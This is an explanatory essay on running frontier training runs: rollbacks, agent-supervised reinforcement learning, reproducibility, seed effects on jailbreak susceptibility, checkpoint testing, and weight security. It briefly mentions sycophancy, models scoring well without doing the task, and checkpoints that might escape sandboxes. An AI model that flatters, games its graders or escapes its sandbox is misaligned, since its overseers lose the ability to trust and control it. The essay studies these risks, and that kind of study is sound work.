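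The monitoring program uses two thresholds to avoid unnecessary rollbacks. Every loss in the window must exceed the lower threshold, so a single bad step doesn't trigger a rollback. The peak must also exceed the higher one, so a loss that has settled slightly above its usual level doesn't trigger one either. If the program detects a spike at step t and the run saves a checkpoint every I steps, training resumes from the last checkpoint, at step ⌊t/I⌋ · I. For example, if the spike is at step 84,114 and the interval is 250, training resumes from step 84,000.

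This formula always gives the nearest checkpoint, which is its weakness, because that checkpoint may already be in the state that leads to the spike. The forty resumes in K2-Horizon are an example.

In *Every FLOP Counts*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a method from Ant Group that takes less compute. The company used it to train Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights. They too distinguish narrow spikes from wide ones, which could push benchmark results close to random guessing. When their software detects a spike, it skips that one update instead of going back to a checkpoint, and puts the batch back at a random later point in training. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for the affected step.

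Skipping a batch and retrying it later makes sense if a spike comes from a combination of data and model state, because the same batch may then be harmless. It also loses only one update, where a rollback may lose thousands. Zeng and colleagues report no wide spikes or divergence after adopting the method, but they had also added other stabilising techniques, so skip-and-retry can't be credited with the whole improvement. The method works only if the damage has not yet reached the weights. If it has, the run would skip one batch after another.

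### Why ByteDance restarts healthy runs

Engineers also stop runs in which nothing has gone wrong. Wan and colleagues report that ten days of a ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 separate runs. Some restarts followed hardware faults, but engineers made others to change the algorithm or the training strategy.

One reason to change a run while it is under way is to make it faster. Settings that work best in a small test are often not the best on thousands of GPUs, so engineers measure the real job and improve it as it runs, for example by combining several operations into one or by dividing the model differently among the machines. In a run that lasts months, each small gain can save far more time than a short stop takes. Engineers also restart the run to try new configurations and to add code for the next stage of training, such as support for longer inputs. When the loss trends badly,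 they may skip batches of data that cause problems or adjust the settings.

ByteDance has reduced the time lost to changing a run's code while it is under way. If a change isn't urgent, its system waits to apply it until the next failure stops the job. For changes that don't affect which machines the job uses, the system replaces the code on the same machines. In tests with 16,384 GPUs, this cut recovery time by a factor of up to 11.

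Waiting for a failure can make later faults harder to trace, though, because the same restart can bring in both a replacement machine and new code. Wan and colleagues note that it is already hard to tell whether a fault soon after a code upgrade comes from a machine or the new code.

### Agents that supervise a run

At the Chinese delivery company Meituan, AI agents now do some of this work. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a system of eight agents that supervises reinforcement learning. Four agents monitor the training signals, rollouts, test scores and speed. If one of them reports a fault or a lack of progress, three others each diagnose the problem and propose changes. They criticise one another's proposals, run tests that need no GPUs, then rank the proposals and vote. Two of the three votes are enough for a recommendation, and the last agent decides whether to apply it.

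The system can apply a change as a hot update, which alters settings while the job continues, or as a cold update, which stops the job and resumes it from a checkpoint with new code or data.

In the longest test, the system supervised a run that taught one of Meituan's models to program. The run used 224 GPUs for 14.7 days and completed 79 training steps. It failed 11 times: seven times because of an invalid number, three times because a worker process or the communication between machines broke down, and once because of an earlier repair. The agents had tightened the limits on the size of each update, lowered the learning rate and switched parts of the calculation to higher precision. One of the precision settings then caused a mismatch between number formats, which stopped the run. The agents turned off that setting and kept the other repairs.

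The model's success rate on software tasks rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1%, and was 63.2% in the last evaluation. The final figure is fairer because the peak is the highest of 15 noisy measurements. The test followed only one run, so it is better evidence that agents can keep a training run going than that they improve the model.

Other tests did include a run with a fixed recipe. In one, Tang and colleagues deliberately started with a crude grader for mathematics. With the fixed recipe, the model's accuracy fell to 56.1% by step 64. In the run supervised by agents, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2%. The agents made several small changes. Four of the six that the paper highlights fixed errors in the original grader, which had misread things like units and multi-part answers, so keeping to the plan would have been a mistake.

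The most detailed record comes from a separate run with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agents made 131 proposals and deployed 20 changes, four of which they later withdrew.

| Kind of change | Proposed | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and data | 110 | 10 |
| Settings of the existing method | 12 | 9 |
| Additions to the reward | 5 | 1 |
| Extra measurements | 1 | 0 |
| New learning rules | 3 | 0 |

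At step 190, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 30.3% for the fixed recipe. The result depended heavily on which model the agents ran on. The best accuracy was 41.6% with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% with the open model GLM-5.2.

The agents are allowed to change rewards, loss functions and data selection, but not the evaluation. The researchers keep control of the task's objectives, new data sources and the budget. This division is sensible, but the reward and the objective are hard to separate because the model learns the objective only through the reward.

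Most of the grading changes were on the safe side of that line. If a grader marks answer B as wrong when B is correct, repairing the grader restores a known correct state. The one addition to the reward, a penalty of 0.02 for repetitive wrong answers, was a new requirement rather than a repair. This penalty looks harmless, but a larger one, or one aimed at something harder to define than repetition, could teach the model a habit that nobody had considered. The agents would notice the habit only if it showed up in the rollouts they read or in the fixed evaluation.

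### Whether anyone planned the finished model

Rules that developers fix beforehand are part of the plan even if nobody knows when they will apply. The rollback formula and Ling's skip-and-retry are examples. Deciding what to do after looking at the results is different.

*K2-V2* describes a change to the learning rate schedule during the main run. In pilot runs with a model of 257 million weights, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end gave a final loss of 2.815, better than the 2.845 from lowering it only to 10% of its peak. But late in the main run, once the learning rate had dropped below 1% of its peak, the overall size of the weights stopped changing and the loss stopped improving. The team suspected that the steps had become too small for the numerical precision of the calculation. It overrode the pilot result and held the learning rate at 1% of its peak from then on, which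 was probably the right decision.

The same change to a run can be part of the plan or a reaction to results, depending on when developers decide on it. They might schedule a new data mixture for step 210,000 before the run starts, or draw up the same mixture at step 200,000 because test scores are disappointing. The weights come out the same either way. Zeng and colleagues monitored benchmark scores throughout Ling-Plus's pretraining and adjusted the data mix several times to improve performance. They raised the share of high-quality text and removed samples on which the loss would not fall, so the model partly reflects what they chose to measure.

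Rollbacks add a form of selection, because each one creates a new branch and the final model descends from the branches that the staff kept. The effect on the model depends on the measure they use to choose. If they discard branches because of spikes in the loss, they are mostly removing damage. Two branches with equally smooth losses may still differ in some untested ability, but this measure doesn't systematically favour either.

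Choosing a branch by its test score is riskier. Suppose five branches are equally good, and chance makes each one's score vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of the five will score about 1.2 points above its true level on average, and the highest-scoring of ten about 1.5. A developer who keeps that branch and reports its score will overstate the model's ability. Choosing by score also favours any branch in which the model has learned to score well without doing the task.

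Developers plan the goal, the procedure and much of the recipe, but not the particular model that results. This is true even if nobody changes the run while it is under way. In the AutoRL experiments, Tang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics with a fixed recipe, and it scored 11.0% on MBPP, a set of programming problems, compared with 33.2% for the baseline model. Presumably nobody had planned that result. A fixed recipe makes such a surprise easier to investigate, because only one recipe could have caused it. After 20 changes, each made in response to the effects of earlier ones, investigators need a good record of what happened.

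For each change, a log would need to show:

- what exactly changed, at which step, and from which checkpoint training continued,
- who or what made the decision, and whether it followed a rule that existed before the results came in,
- the evidence for the change and its expected effect, written down before it took effect,
- anything else that changed in the same restart,
- which branches the staff discarded, and by what measure,
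- the results of tests afterwards, including tests of abilities that the change was not meant to affect.

AutoRL's records already contain much of this. Every proposal includes the problem, the suspected cause, the exact modification and the effect to look for, and the system records when each change took effect and which checkpoints the current run descends from. A list of interruptions would be a poor substitute, because 17 of the 20 changes to Qwen3-4B were hot updates, which did not stop the run.

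Tests of abilities other than the one being trained are easy to leave out, because they cost money and rarely reveal a problem. They did reveal one when Tang and colleagues let Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, supervise the training of Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, slightly better than the 46.7% achieved with the fixed recipe. But it scored 37.7% on MMLU-Pro, against 57.9% with the fixed recipe, and 31.8% on MBPP, against 63.6%. One supervised run can't establish that Codex's changes caused these drops, but testing only mathematics would have missed them.

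## Why a frontier run cannot be repeated

If a frontier model behaves unexpectedly after twenty changes to its training, its developers can rarely afford to look for the cause by training it again without one of those changes. The second run would also differ from the first for other reasons. Repeating a run can mean getting exactly the same weights from the same code, getting a similar model from a different random start, or having another team confirm a finding. Exact repetition is possible but slow. Researchers have tried different random starts only on fairly small models, and almost nobody outside the largest companies could repeat a frontier run at all.

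### Getting the same bits

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so nearly every addition involves rounding, and the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1, but (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, because the representable numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart and the 1 is lost in rounding. Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

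Training consists largely of long sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* what can change the results, and how they trained a model whose pretraining anyone can reproduce exactly, step by step.

| Source of variation | Why the numbers change | What OPEN-1B does |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sums | Different chips split a sum and combine the parts in different orders | Fixes the order of every sum |
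| Multiplying and adding | Some hardware rounds once, some twice | Always rounds twice |
| Numbers very close to zero | Some chips keep them, others replace them with zero | Always replaces them with zero |
| Random numbers | Different chips produce different sequences from the same starting number | Computes each one from the starting number and its position in the sequence |
| Number of machines | The usual software changes the order of the training text when the number of machines changes | Uses one order of text for any number of machines |

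Thinking Machines Lab traces variation in a model's generated text to the number of requests the server processes together, which changes how the software splits its sums. People often blame a race inside the chip, in which the order of additions depends on which part finishes first. Such races occur in some training operations but not when a model generates text, where the same program gives the same output for the same batch of requests. The company sent the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion weights, set to choose the most probable token every time, and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

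K2-Horizon's repeated loss spikes near step 199,538 may show the same effect in training, because one attempt from the same checkpoint got past that point while the others failed. If training were exactly repeatable, every attempt would have had the same result unless the staff changed something between attempts.

Hardware failures make exact repetition harder. If a run continues on fewer machines after a failure, the sums and often the batches change. In experiments for *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each simulated failure removed a group of chips and left less text in the batch until the group returned. To repeat such a run exactly, engineers also have to reproduce its failures at the same points in training.

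Reinforcement learning also makes a run depend on timing. When some servers generate rollouts while others update the weights, a rollout that finishes slightly later may be used in a different update, which changes the weights that generate later rollouts. Some of K2-Horizon's tasks also involved a search engine or a simulated user, either of which may respond differently the next time. A developer who has stored all the rollouts can replay the updates, but can't be sure of generating the same rollouts again.

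Even within one reinforcement-learning system, the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, so the model learns from attempts by a slightly different version of itself. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either corrected for the mismatch statistically or made the two programs' results match bit for bit. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get matching results even if the two programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs.

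### The price of exact repetition

With Thinking Machines Lab's changes to the software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the changes raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with better code for one operation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the overhead from about 62% to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Another project, LLM-42, saves time by enforcing exact results only for the requests that need them.

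According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train deterministically, although this can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's method makes the affected part of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

For everyday engineering, it's enough to repeat a few steps on the same machines. ByteDance's staff replay steps to check new code against the old loss curve. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance also uses repetition to find faulty machines. If the loss becomes an invalid number and the standard hardware tests find nothing, every machine runs one training step of a small reference model with preset weights and input, and ByteDance removes any machine that gives a wrong result.

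Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on different kinds of hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for 29.5 days. An outsider with a suitable personal computer can replay any of the 80,957 training steps and compare the result with the published one. One person could not practically replay them all, so the developers want many volunteers to check different steps.

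OPEN-1B's software ran 6.8 times slower than a well-optimised conventional version on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. A 5.2-fold slowdown would stretch the 54 days that Meta documented for Llama 3 to more than nine months. A frontier developer might see a larger slowdown at first, because the gap on six servers was smaller partly due to a slow network holding back the conventional version. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce some of the overhead.

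An audit of this kind can reveal whether a developer secretly added training data, which is valuable because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). It can't show how the model will behave. It also can't separate the effects of the recipe from those of chance, because an exact copy of a run contains all the same accidents. If engineers repeat a run exactly except for one change, they know the change caused any difference in the result, but an irrelevant change might have made just as much difference. To find out, they need several runs that differ only by chance.

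### Training the same model with another seed

A seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. In pretraining, these usually include the initial weights and the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average test accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, which were also the only two runs with loss spikes.

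Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%. Two models can therefore have the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

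None of those models had learned to refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The researchers took models with 1 billion weights from an earlier project, which had used 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely their non-refusal rates on each prompt matched, after correcting for sampling noise.

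| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe and seed, but separate runs (one recipe only) | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

Changing the seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Which prompts get past a model therefore seems to depend more on its particular pretraining run than on its data.

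Chang and colleagues trained one model twice more with the same seed, starting from bit-identical initial weights and using the same data in the same order. The two new runs differed only in tiny numerical differences between GPU calculations, but their models still correlated at just 0.851. Fixing the seed therefore removes little of the role of chance in a comparison between pretraining runs unless the arithmetic is exact as well.

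However, much carries over between runs. On the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model, another model trained with the same recipe but a different seed failed about 93% as often. The recipe also matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. It accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training, although the margins of error are wide. The type of attack that works best is less consistent. It was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety training.

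The automatic judge in this study missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, while a manual check suggested 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed that models from the same run were more alike. The difference also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million weights, but nobody knows whether it persists in models hundreds of times larger.

### What another team can check

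This gap exists mainly because large runs take so much computing power. The largest seed study that Chang and colleagues mention, by Madaan and colleagues, consists of ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, at about 15,000 GPU-hours per run. The 54 documented days of Llama 3's pretraining took about 21 million GPU-hours on newer chips, roughly 140 times as much as all ten runs together. A company with that much computing power will usually prefer to train a better model than to train the same one again.

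Secrecy rules out most of the remaining chances to repeat a run. Outsiders can query a closed model but can't inspect its weights, training data or code. They can test and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but they often don't know what data it was trained on. Some developers also publish their data and recipes. For K2-Horizon, one of the largest examples, the Institute of Foundation Models released 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of data and 17 code repositories.

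With this material, other teams can repeat the institute's tests, search the pretraining data for test questions, recount the loss spikes, and find which two checkpoints an ability appeared between. They can also change something and continue training from a checkpoint. If a checkpoint contains only weights, they have to start with a fresh optimizer state, but the institute did the same between the flagship's two phases.

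Outsiders can't replay the whole run. The institute released the software that produced its mid-training and post-training data, but not the data itself. Because much of that data came from other AI models, running the software again would produce different text. The institute also deletes most old checkpoints, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, so an outsider who wants to study the trouble near step 199,538 may have to start thousands of steps earlier.

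The release doesn't include two runs of the same model. Four of the models used the same recipe and data, but the 3.7- and 36-billion-weight models saw the data in one order and the 7- and 32-billion-weight models saw it in another. The first pair needed far fewer rollbacks. Something in the second order may have made training less stable, but the difference could also come from the models' sizes or designs, or from luck. Training the 7-billion-weight model again in the first order would help identify the cause, but one extra run might not be enough.

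### Causes without a control run

Drug trials give some patients the treatment and others a placebo, with enough patients that chance differences mostly even out. A frontier developer typically has only one run, which combines all of its changes, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one change or rule out chance by comparing runs.

The figures from Chang and colleagues show how little one run can establish. Suppose a developer trains one model with a new data filter and one without it, and the filtered model fails on jailbreaks 3 percentage points less often. In their study, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. The difference between two single models then has a standard error of √2 × 3.44 ≈ 4.9 points, so the developer would often see a gap of 3 points even if the filter did nothing. Getting the standard error down to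 1.75 points, half of a 3.5-point effect, would take

n = 2 × (3.44 / 1.75)² ≈ 8

runs of each recipe. When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes by one model each, the order was wrong 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe. Larger models may vary less, but a developer with one run per recipe can't measure how much they vary.

Changes can also interact, as they seem to have done in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. For a run with 20 changes, testing each one by leaving it out would take 20 extra runs, and testing every combination would take about a million.

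Developers can avoid some of this expense by branching. They take one checkpoint, train several copies with the change and several without it, and compare the two groups. All the copies share the same training up to the checkpoint, so they differ much less than separate runs would. The correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run suggests that branching works well for changes to safety training, at least in small models.

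But a branch can't show what would have happened with different data from the start, and its result may apply only to the model it came from. Short branches can also mislead. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which branches that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused different requests after identical post-training. To see such an effect, a developer would have to post-train every branch, and post-training took 13.3 days for K2-Horizon's flagship.

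Developers can also run ablations on small models, in which they remove or change one part of the recipe. These take little enough compute to repeat with many seeds, but the effects are often small. Before choosing the flagship's batch size, the Institute of Foundation Models tried halving the batch on small models of three widths. The training loss fell by 2.7% to 5.1%. The loss on held-out text fell by 1.1% and 0.4% at two of the widths and rose by 0.1% at the third. The institute halved the flagship's batch on this evidence, which was reasonable because it had to choose something, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. As the forecasts for K2-Horizon's data mixtures suggest, the best choice for a small model also may not be the best for a large one.

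Defenders of large training runs could point out that other sciences manage without repeating everything. Astronomers can't rerun a supernova, and physicists have only one Large Hadron Collider. But two separate teams built general-purpose detectors there, and both reported the Higgs boson in 2012. Likewise, several teams can test one model as often as they like, each with its own methods. If they all find that it can write working attack code, the finding is reliable even if nobody knows which part of the training produced that ability.

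The comparison with particle physics is fair for claims about a particular model, which matter most when a company decides whether to release it, but weaker for claims about causes. The physicists had a detailed theory of what the new particle should do, and the collider repeated its collisions many times. Developers have no comparable theory of behaviour, and however often they test the same weights, they are still testing the result of a single training run. A developer who trains a successor with the same recipe therefore can't simply reuse the old safety results. Chang and colleagues suggest that even a new run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

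## Intermediate checkpoints as copies of the model

The successive versions of a model within one run may need their own safety tests, just as a new run on the same data may. Every checkpoint is a slightly different model that somebody could load, question, copy or train further. Developers delete most checkpoints but keep some and use them for purposes that have little to do with recovery.

### What a checkpoint contains

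Running a model requires only its weights. Training also uses the optimizer state, which takes up much more space. K2-Horizon's finished flagship is 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. During training, the Institute of Foundation Models keeps a more precise four-byte version of each weight, and the optimizer's two running averages typically take four bytes each. The total of 12 bytes per weight is six times that of the finished model, which matches the factor Wan and colleagues give, and brings a full checkpoint to roughly 5 terabytes. The estimate is realistic, since Reflection AI's 7.7-terabyte checkpoints for Beam take about 15 bytes per weight.

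Someone who obtains only the weights can still train the model further, as the institute did in the flagship's second phase of pretraining. Storing the weights at four bits each loses some quality but shrinks a model of the flagship's size to about 190 gigabytes, which fits on a small portable drive.

During pretraining, no single machine holds the whole model. The Institute of Foundation Models splits the weights and optimizer state among the GPUs, which write their parts of each checkpoint in parallel. Complete copies exist in storage and wherever people run the model. One of the institute's servers has eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, enough to hold all of the flagship's weights. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning requires running the model, so every server or small group of servers that generates them needs a complete, regularly updated copy.

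### How many copies there are

With a save every 250 steps, the flagship's pretraining and mid-training would have produced about 2,000 checkpoints, not counting those on discarded branches. Keeping them all would take about 10 petabytes, so the Institute of Foundation Models usually keeps only every twentieth one as a milestone.

| Copies of the flagship | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regular saves | About 2,000 | Recovery after failures |
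| Milestones | About 100 | Evaluation |
| Late pretraining checkpoints | 4 | Averaging, to start mid-training |
| Reinforcement-learning copies | 5 | Merging into one model |
| Published checkpoints | 68 | Use by outsiders |

The first two numbers are estimates from the length of the run, and the rows overlap. The four checkpoints for averaging were 1,500 steps apart, so three of them fell between milestones and the institute must have kept those for this purpose. It averaged the four because the learning rate had stayed at its peak throughout each phase, and averaging smooths the weights much as lowering the learning rate would have.

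If the 68 published checkpoints contain only weights, at the same precision as the final model, they take up 68 × 758 gigabytes, or about 52 terabytes. That is more than twice the size of the training data the institute released. With optimizer states, they would take up roughly 360 terabytes.

### Which checkpoints developers test

Testing every checkpoint in depth would cost too much. One attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-attack exercise for each of 100 milestones would cost $300,000 to $500,000, based on van Adrichem and colleagues' estimate, and a single attempt provides little evidence. A pretraining checkpoint may also fail a test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, so testers would have to fine-tune it first to find out what it could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California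 and the European Union, treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

Developers therefore have to choose when to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares several companies' policies and finds that they typically provide for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Some early policies also set intervals. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

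These intervals are wide within a single run. If the last test comes at the end of a 450,000-step pretraining run like the flagship's, the previous test would fall at step 112,500 under a fourfold rule and at step 75,000 under a sixfold rule. Even under the fourfold rule, three-quarters of the training and about 1,350 regular saves would lie between the two tests. Multiples of compute make more sense for comparing one generation of models with the next, which is probably what the companies mainly had in mind.

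OpenAI sets no interval for risk assessment in its framework, and says only that assessment may take place during development. Its definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from the storage of a model, but its assessment process applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A dangerous checkpoint that OpenAI has not deployed could therefore fit the definition without going through the process.

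OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This ensures that someone examines the version about to move on, though not every version before it. According to its *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also counts how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each training step during reinforcement learning. It uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

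Tracking the monitors' flags across training steps comes closest to reviewing every version of the model, because the model produces the rollouts as it changes. But this covers only the tasks in the training set and the kinds of misbehaviour the monitors can recognise. For example, rollouts from a week of repairing programs give little evidence of how the model would respond to a question about pathogens.

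Tests of single checkpoints can mislead too. Late in mid-training, the Institute of Foundation Models saw the flagship's scores on MBPP and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, drop briefly with no corresponding change in the loss. The 3.7-billion-weight model's scores dropped in the same way on other tests. A developer that tested for a dangerous ability at such a checkpoint would get a false all-clear. Testing two or three neighbouring checkpoints is a simple precaution.

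### The tested model and the released one

Even the last checkpoint a developer tests may not be the one it releases. In its December 2024 system card for o1, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI said that outside red-teaming and the tests for dangerous capabilities had used a near-final checkpoint. The released version had more post-training, which made it better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

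This is a reasonable judgement about abilities, since a little extra training on formatting is unlikely to teach a model how to make a weapon. The judgement is weaker for behaviour, because small changes in post-training can affect it considerably, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o a few months later. A developer could rerun the cheaper behavioural tests on the exact weights it plans to release, and rely on the earlier results for the expensive capability tests.

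The opposite problem arises before post-training, when a model may already have most of its abilities but has not yet been trained on when to refuse. After its last stage of mid-training, K2-Horizon's flagship scored 84.9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while GLM-5.1, a finished model twice its size, scored 85.5. On the mathematics competition AIME 2026, the unfinished flagship scored 92.5 and GLM-5.1 scored 90.0. The Institute of Foundation Models had included instructions and records of AI agents in mid-training, so its checkpoint had more training of this kind than a model fresh from pretraining. Both tests also consist of exam questions, and the ability to work on a task for hours may depend much more on the reinforcement learning that follows.

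Outsiders have begun to examine checkpoints from closed runs. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to training data, records of interventions in the runs, and selected training checkpoints. One of the claims they will assess is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.

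A team that can choose any milestone checkpoint can search for the point where a tendency first appears. With 100 milestones, this takes about seven tests if the team starts with the middle one and halves the remaining range each time. The method works only if the tendency persists once it has appeared, and it locates that point only to within the gap between two consecutive milestones. For K2-Horizon's flagship, that gap covers about 168 billion tokens of training text.

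### Theft and access

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals fairly cheaply. A late checkpoint is therefore nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and the thief may not mind that it lacks safety training.

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It describes 38 ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

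1. amateurs,
2. professionals looking for easy targets,
3. criminal syndicates and insiders,
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies,
5. those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security roughly in line with one of RAND's levels for each threshold of dangerous capability. The developer therefore has to know what a checkpoint can do before choosing its security level. If a model crosses a threshold between two tests, its checkpoints stay under the old protection until the second test. The simplest solution is to protect the whole run at the level the developer expects the final model to need. Even rough forecasts of dangerous capability would help the developer choose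 that level.

OpenAI's framework lists security measures instead of assigning a RAND level. For unreleased weights, these include encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. The company also screens its staff and restricts outgoing connections by default. Because these measures apply to unreleased weights in general, they should cover intermediate checkpoints as well as release candidates.

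People can't approve every access, though, because a job that saves at every training step, as ByteDance's jobs do, automatically reads and writes copies all day. Requiring two people to approve can control what staff do with the weights, such as exporting them or loading them on another system. The accounts that the training software uses need separate restrictions, since an attacker who takes one over won't need anyone's approval.

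A checkpoint's size gives it some protection, because large files take longer to steal. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying the flagship's 758 gigabytes would take a week, and copying its optimizer state would take about six weeks. The version compressed to four bits per weight would take less than two days, so such a limit works only if somebody is watching the traffic. The limit also slows legitimate backups. The Institute of Foundation Models, for example, runs a scheduled job that copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. A company that limited outgoing data and made similar backups would have to exempt them from the limit and protect a second location.

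Having 2,000 copies is less dangerous than it may sound. Most of them are short-lived, sit in the same secured cluster and differ very little from their neighbours, because 250 steps are less than 0.1% of the run. A thief who has one gains almost nothing from the next, and an attacker who gets into the cluster's storage can take the latest checkpoint however many copies the developer keeps. The copies that ByteDance spreads among its training machines add little risk for the same reason.

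This argument holds for recovery checkpoints. The risk depends mainly on how many separate places hold a complete copy, and on how many people and programs can reach each one. If three places each have an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, however many checkpoints each place holds. The argument doesn't cover copies sent outside the cluster for backups, evaluations or other teams, and these tend to be kept the longest.

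Deleting more checkpoints would do little to reduce this risk, and it would make problems discovered months later harder to trace. Staff can only narrow a problem's origin to the interval between two surviving milestones. Encrypting old milestones and storing them offline seems better than deleting them or leaving them where any researcher can load them.

### Reuse inside the company

Developers also use checkpoints in further training. The Institute of Foundation Models started the programming copies of its 3.7- and 7-billion-weight models from a checkpoint trained on mathematics, because that worked better than starting from the end of mid-training. To stop the same two models from repeating themselves, the institute collected examples of their repetitive output and trained them to prefer other text. In the final stage for its smallest model, the institute trained the model on text it had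 generated, with guidance from several teacher models.

Some reuse is meant to improve security. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI recommends letting checkpoints from frontier runs attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models work (quoted in The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI asks for a safety analysis first, which is wise because a checkpoint that can find a way out of a sandbox might also use it.

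A checkpoint can still be useful after the model built from it is abandoned. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests, but hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Reusing the base model makes sense if the problem arose in later training, but if the problem was already there, the successors may inherit it. OpenAI could look for evidence by training several copies of the base model with different rewards. If the same problem kept returning, the base model would be the likelier source.

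According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that staff be able to easily identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove the effects of its outputs if necessary.

To meet this standard, a developer needs something like a family tree that records, for each checkpoint, which checkpoints it started from, which models produced its training data, and which models graded its rollouts. If a model turned out to be misaligned, staff could follow the links forward to everything it had influenced. The records needn't be large. At 100 bytes per rollout, recording which model produced and which model graded each of Beam's 100 million rollouts would take 10 gigabytes, about 1/75 the size of one copy of the K2-Horizon flagship's weights.

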